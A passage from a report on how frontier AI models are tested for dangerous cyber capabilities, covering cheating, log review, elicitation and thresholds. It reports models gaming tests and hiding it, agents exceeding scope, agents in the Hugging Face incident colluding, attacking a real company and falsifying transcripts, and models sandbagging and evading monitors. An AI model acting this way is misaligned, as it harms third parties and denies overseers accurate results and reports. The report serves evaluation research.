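The claim that the Astra models can defeat a "hardened" network is harder to judge. AISI says the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating, which depends partly on what counts as hardened. The network followed many standard defensive practices, but besides the missing Windows defence, its systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. It was also small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the forgotten old systems that most companies have. An attacker has less to search in a smaller network, but also fewer mistakes to exploit. Zero Energy was therefore easier than a real target in some ways and harder in others, and AISI admits that it can't quantify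 how much harder it was than The Last Ones. The result is good evidence that the models can defeat careful standard defences when there are no active defenders, but weaker evidence about a company that also has a security team and up-to-date software.

Some press reports also compared the five months AISI took to build the range with the 5 hours 18 minutes GPT-6.2 Astra took in its fastest run. The test can't support that comparison, because building a test and passing it are different tasks. A fair comparison would need human attackers working on the same network.

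### What can make a score wrong

Zero Energy was new and had no internet access, which protected it against leaked answers, but older tests are more exposed to them. NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, calls it "solution contamination" when an agent solves a task with information that the evaluator did not intend it to have and that would not exist in the real situation. For example, a real attacker can search the web for documentation but can't look up a published solution for breaking into a company's network.

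Answers can also leak into training data. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39.0% on the set that OpenAI rebuilt from recent flaws, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Leaked answers may not explain the whole drop, because the recent flaws may be harder to exploit. An evaluator could check by testing an older model on both sets, if its training ended before any of the flaws were disclosed. If that model also did much worse on the new set, difficulty would explain at least part of the drop.

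A faulty environment can raise or lower a score. The router error in Zero Energy made the task easier. Other faults make a task impossible, which makes the model's score too low. If 10 tasks in a set of 100 can't be solved and a model solves 72 of the rest, its score is 72%, but its success rate on working tasks is 80%. Impossible tasks also give a model more reason to look for a way around the test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a task that staff had accidentally made unsolvable. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach AISI's own test systems. The attempt set off a security alert but caused no damage.

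AISI says a model cheats when it breaks a task's rules or goes outside the task's scope to reach the goal by a shortcut, whether or not it intends to deceive. Every model AISI checked tried to cheat on some of AISI's cyber tasks, and more capable models did not cheat consistently more or less often than weaker ones.

Cheating can greatly change a score. In *Every Model Cheats*, a study for the security company Dreadnode, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. With the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating. Counting those passes as failures lowers the success rate to 26.1%. The average model would therefore have crossed a 40% capability threshold only by cheating.

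The strictest instructions, which warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four models cheated more often when warned. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a clear rule in the prompt makes the scores valid.

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Rates varied widely by model. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent assigned to free storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

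These rates come from everyday work, and a model may behave differently on a hacking test that it can't solve, so they are more useful for deciding how suspicious to be than for correcting a score. If Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0% rate carried over to a test with 12 runs, the chance of at least one cheating run would be about 63%. At GPT-6.2 Astra's lower rate, it would still be about 9%. The runs are therefore worth checking even when a model has a low rate on Gray Swan's test.

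A model may also recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour. In a capability test, the main worry is that it deliberately does badly, which makes a dangerous model look safe. In a propensity test, the worry is that it behaves well only because it expects to be watched. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that in a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. (OpenAI's earlier figure of 56% for GPT-5.6 Sol seems to come from a closely related test, and the difference is a reason to record exact conditions.) Better training may well explain the drop, but the incident was in the news for weeks before Astra's release, so a regulator could reasonably ask how OpenAI checked that the model had not recognised the scenario.

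### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, almost all of these problems occurred in a single evaluation. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether models can exploit known software flaws, with tens of thousands of agents that were each supposed to work alone. Some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on an unreleased internal model. OpenAI later let two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, work at its offices for six days. They published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

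Some ExploitGym tasks were impossible because the flaw in question didn't allow an attack. The developers had not intended this, but it can be hard to tell whether a flaw allows one. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and on 8 July some of them found a way to communicate. About 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. By 11 July hundreds of them were attacking Hugging Face, and about 700 took part in the attack in total. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring software worked, rather than to steal answers.

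The agents knew they were in a test and had a detailed theory of how it worked. Within hours they had found a general way to produce the answers. They didn't simply submit them, because they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed the scorer would check how each agent had obtained its answer. METR's understanding is that OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting those answers. The scores would then have measured their skill at defeating the test rather than at exploiting the flaws.

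Cooperation between the agents can also make the true uncertainty much larger than the calculated margin of error. Evaluators who calculate this margin from repeated runs usually assume that the runs are independent. But if hundreds of agents share what they learn, one discovery can turn hundreds of failures into successes at once.

Runs like these are therefore nearly worthless as a measurement of what ExploitGym was built to test. But the incident is stronger evidence of what the models can do than most test results are, because the agents broke into a real company that had not agreed to take part. That leaves little doubt about external validity. The incident can't provide a success rate, because nobody designed it as a trial or can say how often it would happen again.

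### Reading the logs

Log review is the main remedy for most of these problems. A log, or transcript, records what the model did in a run, what the computers returned and, if the evaluator has access to it, the model's written reasoning. An evaluator can read the log to find out whether a success came from the intended skill and whether a failure came from a broken tool.

Some runs are too long for people to read in full. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. Much of that is probably earlier text that the scaffold fed back to the model at each turn, but even if only a tenth were new, one person would need about nine working weeks to read a single run. AISI and CAISI, which wrote the joint guidance on log analysis, so both combine software with human review. In its study of cheating, AISI used a language model to check each run and mark suspicious actions. Staff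 revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated how many cases it missed by testing it on cheating that people had already found. For its own study, NIST had people confirm every case of successful cheating it reported.

Checking the alarms removes false positives but can't recover the cases the monitor missed. If a monitor catches 80 of 100 known examples of cheating, and people confirm 40 of its alarms in 1,000 new runs, the best estimate is 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50 cheating runs. Even this is probably too low, because the known examples are the ones people could find, and the monitor may do worse on kinds of cheating nobody has seen. AISI therefore presents its rates as lower bounds. It also says that it manually reviews transcripts for all its published capability results and that, to the best of its knowledge, none includes a model that cheated successfully.

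Different reviews can find very different rates of cheating. According to Kouremetis, NIST found cheating in 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a common set of hacking tasks, and another study found it in 3.4% of successful runs, while he found it in 37.1% of successful runs. He considers the earlier figures serious underestimates, and they may be, but the three reviews covered different models and samples, and NIST was analysing old data collected for other purposes. NIST's figure is also a share of all runs, not just successful ones. An evaluator who reports a cheating rate should state which runs it is a share of.

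Asking a model whether it cheated is a poor substitute for reading the log. In AISI's experiments, models did not reliably admit to cheating, and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. Claude Opus 4.7, which could vary how much reasoning it wrote, rarely wrote any for the cheating action. AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

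The log can also be false. The agents in the Hugging Face incident researched how to alter their own transcripts, and METR found small-scale falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Evaluators can reduce this risk by keeping a second record on machines that the model can't reach and comparing the two. METR's data also did not capture all of the agents' communication, and because there were more than a thousand very long transcripts, METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it calls often unreliable.

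AISI warns that faster release cycles could leave too little time for the checks needed for a high-confidence result, and cites METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as an example of one significantly affected by cheating. Evaluators who run out of time can still report how many runs reviewers have checked. If a model passed 60 of 100 tasks, and reviewers had confirmed that 45 of those passes were free of cheating but had not read the other 15, the pass rate without cheating would be between 45% and 60%, assuming the reviewers made no mistakes. NIST expects the problem to grow if more capable models also get better at finding new ways to cheat.

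## Elicitation and how hard the evaluator tried

Reading the logs can confirm that a model's successes were genuine. Failures are harder to interpret, because the evaluator may not have tried hard enough. Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. The EU Code of Practice, in the Future of Life Institute's online copy, defines it as technical work that systematically enhances a model's abilities, so that evaluators can measure the full range "that can likely be attained".

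The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model shows in a test and what it could show if the evaluator tried harder. It can be large. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which better elicitation improved performance about as much as five to twenty times more training computation would have. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a claim about a model's ability that doesn't describe how the model was elicited is only a claim about "a testing configuration".

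### Typical use, a given attacker and the upper bound

How hard an evaluator should try depends on what the result is for. If the result is meant to show typical use, the evaluator tests the public product as customers get it. Some elicitation is still necessary, because a confusing prompt or a missing tool that the real product has would make the score too low.

For most misuse threat models, the evaluator wants to know the best result a particular kind of attacker could get. AISI points out that attackers differ in elicitation skill, subject knowledge and computing resources. A lone novice might retry a question a few times in a chat window, while a criminal group could build its own scaffold and run it thousands of times.

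The evaluator therefore has to describe the attacker precisely enough to choose settings. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that grades companies' safety policies, gave 75% on this point to a policy that promised to match attackers' resources, and called for more detail on those resources. An evaluator could borrow the more concrete description in the Code of Practice's rules on protecting models from theft, which is about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. If one attempt at a task costs about €10, a tenth of the €1 million would buy 10,000 attempts.

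The upper bound is the most anyone could get from the model, including with methods not yet invented. Nobody can measure this directly. METR (2024) set a more reachable target in its example guidelines: the abilities people could bring out "with plausible amounts of post-training enhancement". METR reasoned that someone might steal the model and retrain it, that the many users of a public model would try many approaches, and that a developer might have adjusted a model to fail the particular tasks in the test.

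### The levers and what to record

Changing the prompt is the easiest way for an evaluator to affect a model's score. According to Apollo Research, Sclar and colleagues found in 2023 that small changes in prompt formatting moved some open models' scores by up to 76 percentage points. Apollo also cites an Anthropic finding that relabelling answer options from (A) to (1) could change accuracy by about five points. Newer models may be less sensitive, but an evaluator should check this rather than assume it. The record should contain the exact instructions, including any hints, and the versions the evaluator tried and rejected.

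Tools and scaffolds matter most in agent tasks. A long run produces more text than the model can take in at once, so the scaffold may use compaction, which replaces earlier turns with a summary. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that scaffolds have a huge effect on agent scores, especially for weaker models. It also reports that the biggest source of evaluation errors is faults at the API provider, the service the evaluator uses to access the model. The evaluator should record the tools, the scaffold version, the compaction rule, the provider and the exact model version.

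When a model attempts a task more than once, the record should state the number of attempts, any feedback the model received between them, and how they were scored. For example, a task might count as solved if any attempt succeeds, or the score might be the average over all attempts.

The inference budget may be a limit on tokens, turns, time or money. The evaluator should state which tokens count towards it, how much reasoning effort the model used, and how many runs ended because they hit the limit. If 40 of 50 failed runs ran out of tokens, the result is weak evidence of what the model would do with more. If the model stopped before the limit in all 50, a bigger budget alone would probably not help.

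Further training can teach a model to use its tools properly or to stop refusing. Anyone who has the model's weights can do this. The evaluator should describe the training data, how closely it resembled the test tasks, and how much computation the training used. An evaluator who did no further training should say so and explain why.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the July 2026 best-practice guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, asks evaluators to record whether safeguards were on or off and to justify the choice. If evaluators used jailbreaks, the record should describe them and their effect. The model may still refuse some tasks. METR's guidelines class a refusal as a "spurious" failure, meaning one that a little work would remove, and allow evaluators to count the run as a success, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra.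 They also allow evaluators to fix the problem and run the task again, which gives better evidence.

### Keeping the reported tasks separate

AISI's elicitation protocol, a July 2025 checklist, starts with a baseline, a choice of analysis and a small pilot study. Without the baseline, nobody can tell how much the elicitation added. The evaluator then fixes obvious failures and tries out prompts, tools and scaffolds. AISI staff also report changes that did not help, so that colleagues don't repeat them. AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and treats the more intuitive parts of the checklist as norms that will change.

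The International Network's version builds on AISI's protocol and on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which opened a draft for public comment in January 2026. The evaluator divides the test items into three sets that don't overlap:

- an exploratory set of perhaps two to five items, for trying things by hand
- a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the items, for choosing prompts and settings
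- an evaluation set, typically 20–30%, for the reported score only.

The evaluator logs each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results, and does not look at the evaluation set until tuning is complete. The International Network describes tuning on the same items used for the reported results as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

This mistake can inflate a score through chance alone. Suppose an evaluator has 25 evaluation items and 20 equally good prompts, each with a true success rate of 50%. If the evaluator tries all 20 prompts on these items and reports the best score, that score will average about 68%, assuming the prompts' results are independent. In practice, different prompts often fail on the same items, so luck usually inflates the score less. If the evaluator instead chooses a prompt on the tuning set and runs it once on the 25 items,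 the expected score is 50%.

Reading the failed runs can inflate the score further. An evaluator who sees a model overlook a particular file may add "check the configuration files" to the prompt. This helps on the tasks that the evaluator has read, but perhaps not on others.

An inflated score in a safety test overstates the danger, which can lead to costly and unnecessary precautions. It can also make a later model that is tested properly look weaker than its predecessor.

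Splitting a task set makes the measured success rate less precise. AISI has used a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, and 30% of that is only 21. With one run on each of those 21 tasks and a success rate near 50%, the standard error would be about 11 percentage points. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute number of tuning items usually matters more. A cyber range such as Zero Energy is a single task, so the evaluator can't split it. The nearest equivalent is to tune the scaffold on other ranges and fix every setting before the first scored run.

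### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With a 5% success rate per attempt, this is about 40% for 10 attempts and 92% for 50. An evaluator who tries once will therefore probably see a failure on a task that an attacker with 50 attempts would probably complete.

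This calculation works for a single task but can be badly wrong for an average over many. Suppose a model averages 5% on a set of tasks.

| How the 5% arises | Solved within 10 tries | Solved within 50 tries |
|---|---:|---:|
| Every task has a 5% success rate | 40% | 92% |
| Half the tasks have a 10% rate, the rest 0% | 33% | 50% |
| One task in 20 always succeeds, the rest never do | 5% | 5% |

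The evaluator can tell these cases apart only by running each task several times and reporting the results for each task. Even then, a few runs provide little information about rare successes. A model with a true success rate of 45% on a task would still fail five times in a row about 5% of the time.

Repeated attempts help an attacker only if they can tolerate failures and can tell when an attempt has succeeded. Someone breaking into a computer usually knows at once whether it worked, but a failed attempt may alert the defenders. A novice following a laboratory protocol may wait days for a result and then not know which step went wrong.

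*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of feedback by letting models submit up to 999 answers within one run. Models were told either whether each answer was right or only that it had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, resubmission added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, it added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. Feedback had no significant benefit on the other three benchmarks.

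Even the scores without feedback are generous, because a run got credit if any of its answers was correct, whether or not the model could tell which one. When only the first or the last answer counted, success rates fell on most benchmarks. An evaluator should therefore give the model the kind of feedback that the attacker in the threat model would have.

### Larger budgets in cyber tests

Until late 2025, limiting models to a modest inference budget rarely changed a result much, because they soon got stuck. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with results from Irregular, found that this no longer held. Each organisation tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of its private cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used compaction or a similar method so that the models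 could keep track of long runs.

Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. Newer models gained more from the larger budgets than older ones did. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the score. In AISI's example, a model might score 5% with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is about 5.4 points per doubling, so at the same rate another 25 points would take 1.25 billion tokens.

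The 50-million-token runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At the average price, running 71 tasks five times each would cost about $3,550 per model. That is hardly an obstacle for a government evaluator, though the cost of billion-token budgets would be. AISI cautions that its samples were too small to give precise success rates, and that it couldn't fully separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's.

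McFadyen and colleagues, also at AISI, then tested whether the finding extends beyond cyber. They ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks, with five runs per task in each feedback condition. The gains below are averages across the models, measured from the top of the usual budget range.

| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Budget tested | Gain in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
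| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath result is rough because it comes from only 12 tasks and the gain varied widely between models. The small gains in software engineering partly reflect budgets that were already large. On HealthBench, by contrast, even a budget more than 600 times larger made almost no difference. None of these benchmarks measures help with biological weapons, so the cyber result is a reason to test larger budgets in biological evaluations but doesn't show that they would matter.

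The researchers also reused AISI's cyber data and checked whether scores were still rising at the budget limit. They compared the score *y* at the limit with the score at half the limit:

*g* = [*y*(limit) − *y*(limit ÷ 2)] ÷ log₁₀ 2

Here *g* is the gain in points per tenfold increase in tokens, and a value below 1 counted as a plateau. On the 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still above 1 at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. The capture-the-flag test is sensitive enough that a model can count as still rising because it solved two more runs. With five runs per task, each model has 355 runs, so one success in the second half of the token budget gives *g* ≈ 0.9 and two give *g* ≈ 1.9.

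The effect on estimates of overall ability is larger. AISI's mid-2026 follow-up, *More compute, more capability*, used the 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the strongest models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. Progress over the past year also looked about 60% faster at the larger budget. No model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens.

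The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, because AISI says the longest task in its narrow cyber suite takes 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 scored close to 100% on the longest tasks with only 2.5 million tokens. For models this strong, a larger token budget on the same suite can reveal little more, so the evaluator needs harder tasks.

### The Code's standard and what developers reported

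Appendix 3.2 of the Code of Practice requires at least "state-of-the-art" elicitation in the full assessment before release. Signatories must minimise the risks of under-elicitation and of the model deceiving evaluators, for example by underperforming on purpose. They must at least match the elicitation abilities of relevant misusers and the expected conditions of use, such as the tools customers will connect to the model. The appendix mentions test-time computation, rate limits, scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and prompts as things to adjust, but sets no token budget or number of attempts.

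Appendix 3.4 adds that evaluation teams need enough computing power for long, parallel and repeated runs, and enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that lower the score. It describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods, far longer than AISI and Apollo Research had with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers had reported with the standard in Appendix 3.2. It found relevant techniques for three of them:

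- Anthropic, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, reported flexible token limits in cyber tests, up to five attempts per question in a virology test, prompts revised after studying failures, and versions of the model trained not to refuse.
- OpenAI, for GPT-5, reported 12 attempts per capture-the-flag task. It also mentioned custom training, scaffolds and prompts, without specifying which evaluations used each one.
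- Google DeepMind, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, reported 10 to 50 attempts in cyber tests, along with scaffolds, tools and varied prompts.

The entry for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is "Not Mentioned", so a reader of their documents could not have told whether a low score meant that the model lacked the capability or that the test was too weak to reveal it. These companies may have done elicitation work without publishing it, and the Code binds only its signatories. The comparison also covers models that are now more than a year old.

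The three fuller entries don't show that the elicitation was good enough either. A list of techniques doesn't show how much each one raised the score or whether the evaluator stopped too early. A regulator needs the log of changes and the scores at several budgets to judge that.

### When an evaluator may stop

No test can show that elicitation was complete, because someone may always find a better method. An evaluator can stop once the model crosses the relevant capability threshold, since more elicitation would not reverse the result. Incomplete elicitation is a problem when the model scores below the threshold, because a better method might have raised the score above it.

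METR's 2024 guidelines contain an explicit stopping rule for elicitation. The evaluator works on a development set and sorts the failures by cause. Spurious failures, such as a bug that cuts off the instructions, have an easy fix that works on nearly every task. Real failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult concept, have no obvious fix. Trade-offs fall between the two, because a fix for one task could harm performance on another. The evaluator fixes all the spurious failures and stops after dealing with every major type of failure, or after dealing with the five most important causes if new types keep appearing.

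The evaluators then state that they don't expect another team to improve the score much, and ideally another team later tries. METR called these recommendations informed guesses and had not yet tested them in a full evaluation. The number five is also somewhat arbitrary. But a reviewer can check whether the evaluator followed the rule by reading the failed runs, which is easier than checking a general assurance of best efforts.

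A flat curve of score against budget is also useful evidence. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking when extra computation stops letting a model complete new tasks. A flat result applies only to the scaffold and tools tested, though, and a better scaffold could make the curve rise again.

Evaluators could also use cost to decide when to stop. Irregular proposed measuring the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. AISI found that this first falls and then rises as the budget grows, and suggested that evaluators look for the lowest point. Suppose 100 runs at $2 each produce two successes, 100 at $10 produce 20, and 100 at $40 produce 25. The cost per success is then $100, $50 and $160. The $10 budget is the most economical, but an attacker who badly wants one particular target may be willing to pay $40 per run. The attacker's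 means are therefore a better limit for a dangerous-capability test than the lowest cost per success.

An evaluator could combine these ideas in a rule written before the test begins. For a criminal gang with an assumed budget of $50,000 per target, the evaluator might continue until:

- the attempts and tokens per task match what the gang could afford, or the last doubling of the budget has brought no new task within reach
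- reviewers have read the failed runs and found no cause with an easy fix
- a second team has spent a week on the tuning set without a large improvement.

If the model's release date arrives before all the conditions are met, the evaluator should report which ones remain unmet. The result can still be useful, but it supports only a claim about the effort that went into the test.

A model that underperforms on purpose, known as sandbagging, could satisfy all these conditions. Its curve would be flat and its mistakes could look real. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested how well evaluators detect this. One team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to hide some of their ability. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify those two by reading transcripts, varying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. The second team classified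 only one of the five models correctly and mistook all three honest models for sandbaggers. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

Training worked much better for eliciting capabilities than for detecting sandbagging. Training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in the models that were hiding it. It sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. An evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do can report the higher score without settling whether the model sandbagged. The demonstration has to come from the tuning set and show the same kind of task as the test, because training on other tasks did not reliably work.

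Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training for now, but they tested it on models trained to underperform, all built from one open model. It might not work on a model that hides its ability without having been trained to. Evaluators who can't train the model should state that they haven't tested for sandbagging this way, and a regulator could then ask the developer to run the training and report the new score.

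## Thresholds and when a score counts as dangerous

A score is a reason to act only when compared with a standard, and people use "threshold" for several standards. A capability threshold describes in words an ability that calls for further precautions. An indicator score is a test result that the evaluator treats as a sign that a model has that ability or is close to it. A risk tolerance is the amount of harm that a company or regulator will accept, ideally expressed as a probability and a severity.

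### From tolerated harm to a test score

In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, the tolerance comes first and the other standards follow from it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator will accept one successful attack on a power grid every ten years. Criminal gangs make 20 attempts a year and 0.2% of them succeed, or one every 25 years. The tolerance allows the success rate to rise to 0.5%, so the capability threshold is the ability to make an attempt two and a half times as likely to succeed. Experts estimate that a model scoring 40% on a certain task set would have this effect, and that the gangs' success rate rises linearly with the score. The evaluator sets the indicator score at 30% to leave a margin.

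Someone can loosen one of these standards while the others stay the same. If the evaluator raises the indicator score to 60% but leaves the published threshold and tolerance unchanged, a model could push the gangs' success rate to 0.65%, or one successful attack every 7.7 years, before anyone acted. Switching to harder tasks while keeping the 30% mark would have a similar effect. The standard can also weaken without anyone changing it. If cheap AI doubles attempts to 40 a year, a success rate of 0.5% means one successful attack every five years.

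The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's policy on catastrophic risks, lists two changes that anyone comparing only the capability thresholds would have missed. In May 2025 Anthropic left those thresholds alone but narrowed the security standard that applies once a model crosses certain ones, so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that misuse was more likely to come through jailbreaks. In February 2026 it changed how it decides what risk is acceptable. It had promised to reduce its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now lists recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone, and separate plans for itself.

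### Ruling in and ruling out

A test rules in a capability when success is enough to conclude that the model has it. The tasks should be at least as hard as the real activity, and the evaluator has to exclude cheating, leaked answers and unintended help.

A test rules out a capability when failure is enough to conclude that the model lacks it. The tasks should be easier than the real activity, so that any model capable of that activity would pass. The evaluator also needs strong elicitation and a margin below the threshold large enough to cover what a better scaffold would add and how much the model might improve before the next test.

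Nobody knows how large that margin should be. Anthropic's first policy included a sixfold buffer, which it dropped in October 2024 because the science was too immature to support a precise figure. Deliberate underperformance makes the problem worse. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could do badly on evaluations on purpose without being detected. This weakens any claim that a model like Astra lacks a given ability, though it doesn't weaken the evidence that Astra has dangerous cyber abilities.

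A developer can also reach the right conclusion from a test that doesn't support it. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research. It relied partly on a survey about how its models were used internally. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that the survey's sample was too small and its answers too coarse to show much. Anthropic had also counted a missing response as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own evaluations and the lack of public reports of such automation supported that conclusion. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone.

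### What a small number of runs can establish

If a model fails every one of *n* independent runs, its true success rate may still be above zero. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the highest success rate at which a streak of *n* failures would still happen 5% of the time. It is the value of *p* that solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For larger numbers of runs this is close to 3 ÷ *n*. The same calculation in reverse gives a lower bound when every run succeeds.

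| Runs | Upper bound if all fail | Lower bound if all succeed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 45% | 55% |
| 12 | 22% | 78% |
| 20 | 14% | 86% |
| 59 | 5% | 95% |
| 299 | 1% | 99% |

Showing that a strong model has a capability takes few runs. Five successes in a row are enough to put its success rate above 50%, and the 12 successes of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy put its rate on that network above 78%. Ruling out a success rate of even 1% takes 299 failures in a row, or 473 runs if exactly one succeeds. At $168 a run, the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, 299 runs would cost about $50,000.

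Even a 1% success rate may be too high. An attacker who has a 1% chance on each attempt and can try 50 times has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. To show with 95% confidence that this chance is below 5%, the evaluator would need to see about 2,900 attempts fail in a row.

Easier tasks can reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose experts agree that any model able to do the real task 1% of the time would succeed on a simplified version at least 30% of the time. Nine failures in a row on the simplified version would then exclude the 1% rate, because such a model would fail all nine runs at most about 4% of the time (0.7⁹). This takes 290 fewer runs but relies on an assumption about how the two tasks are related, and a regulator should ask for the evidence behind it.

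These bounds account only for chance. If a tool is broken, all 299 runs will fail, and the calculation will still give an upper bound of 1%. The evaluator has to add a separate margin for such errors. For instance, if better elicitation could plausibly double the success rate, 20 failures support a bound of about 28% instead of 14%.

### Fixing the rule before the test

An evaluator can write down before the first run which results will count as dangerous and what will happen next. For a capability threshold at a 20% success rate and a test of 20 runs, the rule might be:

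- with eight or more successes, the company treats the model as above the threshold, because the lower bound is above 20%
- with no successes, it treats the model as below the threshold, because the upper bound is 14%
- with one to seven successes, the result is unclear, and the company applies the precautions until further tests settle it.

Without such a rule, a company can dismiss three successes as flukes while a critic treats them as proof of a dangerous capability. Setting the rule in advance also makes it harder to report results selectively. A model with a true success rate of 5% will fail all 20 runs about 36% of the time. If the evaluator runs three batches with slightly different settings and reports only the one with the fewest successes, the chance of reporting no successes rises to about 74%.

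Trust is another reason to honour thresholds. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects companies to be cautious about a model that is obviously risky but technically below the threshold. He would still like them to honour thresholds they think shouldn't count, because a commitment that applies only when the company agrees with it adds little to the company's judgement.

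The reply is that new models make old rules obsolete. Anthropic stopped using prespecified evaluations in October 2024, partly because its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance. It argued that fixed tests might miss new risks or trigger precautions long before a model was dangerous. Its first policy had required stronger safeguards once a model could copy itself and survive on its own, but Anthropic later decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, didn't justify those safeguards. A pass mark on ExploitBench would also have been of little use once Astra scored 100% and OpenAI suspected leaked answers.

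This is a good argument against a score that stays in force for years, but a much weaker one against a score fixed the week before a test, when the evaluator already knows the model's approximate ability and which tasks are out of date. When a rule has to change, the company can report the result once under both the old and new versions, so outsiders can tell whether the change altered the decision.

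A commitment about what happens after a model crosses a threshold is harder to keep, because keeping it costs money. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of 2025, the company could deploy a model if its abilities were far enough below the thresholds or if the required safeguards were in place. According to the commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders believe that Anthropic broke its commitments when it gave up its promise not to release potentially unsafe models if another company had done so first. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause alone, those with the weakest protections set the pace. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act too. Anthropic may be right about competition, but outsiders can no longer predict from the policy alone what it will do when a model crosses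 a threshold.

### How developers word their thresholds

OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks and the thresholds in Anthropic's July 2026 policy differ in whose abilities they describe and how much they leave unspecified.

| Threshold | Who acts | Ability | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cyber (Critical) | The model, without human intervention or with only a broad goal | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets | How many is "many", and what "hardened" means |
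| Anthropic, known chemical or biological weapons | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Get significant help to make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe | How much help is "significant" |
| Anthropic, new chemical or biological weapons | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Does without one of the few hundred world-leading specialists it would otherwise need | How reliably the team must succeed |
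| Anthropic, sabotage by AI | AI systems that people rely on heavily | Could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe substantially more likely | What counts as "plausible" |
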